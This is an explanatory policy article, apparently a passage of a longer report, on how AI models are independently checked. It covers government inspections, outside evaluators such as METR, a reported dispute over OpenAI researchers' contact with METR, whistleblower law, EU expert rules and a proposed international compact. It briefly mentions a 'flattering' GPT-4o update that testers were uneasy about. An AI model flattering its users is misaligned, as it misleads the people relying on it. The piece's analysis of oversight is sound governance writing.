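The government could give the public better evidence without revealing how its tests work. For example, it could publish how many models it had examined in a year, how many it had asked for changes to, how many it had delayed, and which kinds of risk it had tested for. People could then see whether the inspectors ever objected to anything. An independent body with security clearance could also re-examine a few of the models that had passed.

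### Outside evaluators and the people they talk to

Developers also invite private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do. These evaluators may understand the models better than most officials do, but they depend on the developer for access and on its staff to tell them much of what tests cannot show. Before the release of the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, an outside evaluator could have learned that testers were uneasy only if someone had told them.

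A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned communication with METR. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

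Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI was right, the case could make its remaining staff more guarded with evaluators, because people who are unsure what they may share have reason to share less. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, METR or any other evaluator might receive the same documents as before but hear fewer of the staff's doubts.

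California's whistleblower protection doesn't clearly cover staff who talk to private evaluators. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and colleagues who can investigate the problem. It doesn't list private evaluators, though other employment laws may apply. In the EU, an official who inspects a system under the AI Office's supervision can question staff directly, and the company risks penalties if the answers are incomplete. An employee who answers is helping the company meet its legal duty, which is safer than volunteering information to an evaluator.

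The Commission's rules on experts address a different, financial threat to independence. When it appoints someone to examine a general-purpose model, it must consider whether that person shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider their earlier work for the Commission. The developer can object to an expert but, unlike HireVue, does not choose one.

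These checks may rule out some of the people who know most, since many experts on testing advanced models gained their experience by working with the developers. The Commission has to consider contracts with developers, but they don't automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission published the declarations of interest its experts have to make, the public could better judge the result.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more regular private system that grades audits of leading developers by how much assurance they provide. The public would learn more from these grades than from a single certificate, because they would show which developers had allowed a deeper examination. But a developer could still choose the shallowest audit unless its customers, insurers or a law required more.

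### Britain's proposed compact

Inspections also stop at borders, even though models are used across them. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October whether their models' breaches had affected organisations in the EU, which suggests that the companies' public statements in July had not made this clear.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek the agreement, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. A parliamentary committee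 had called for such a law in September.

"Independent checks" could mean anything from tests by an evaluator the developer invites to inspections by an official with a legal right to the model's weights. Governments could therefore agree on the phrase without changing what any inspector sees. Incident disclosure may be easier to specify, because the EU and California already require reports and governments would only need to share them. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but it does not mention regulators abroad.
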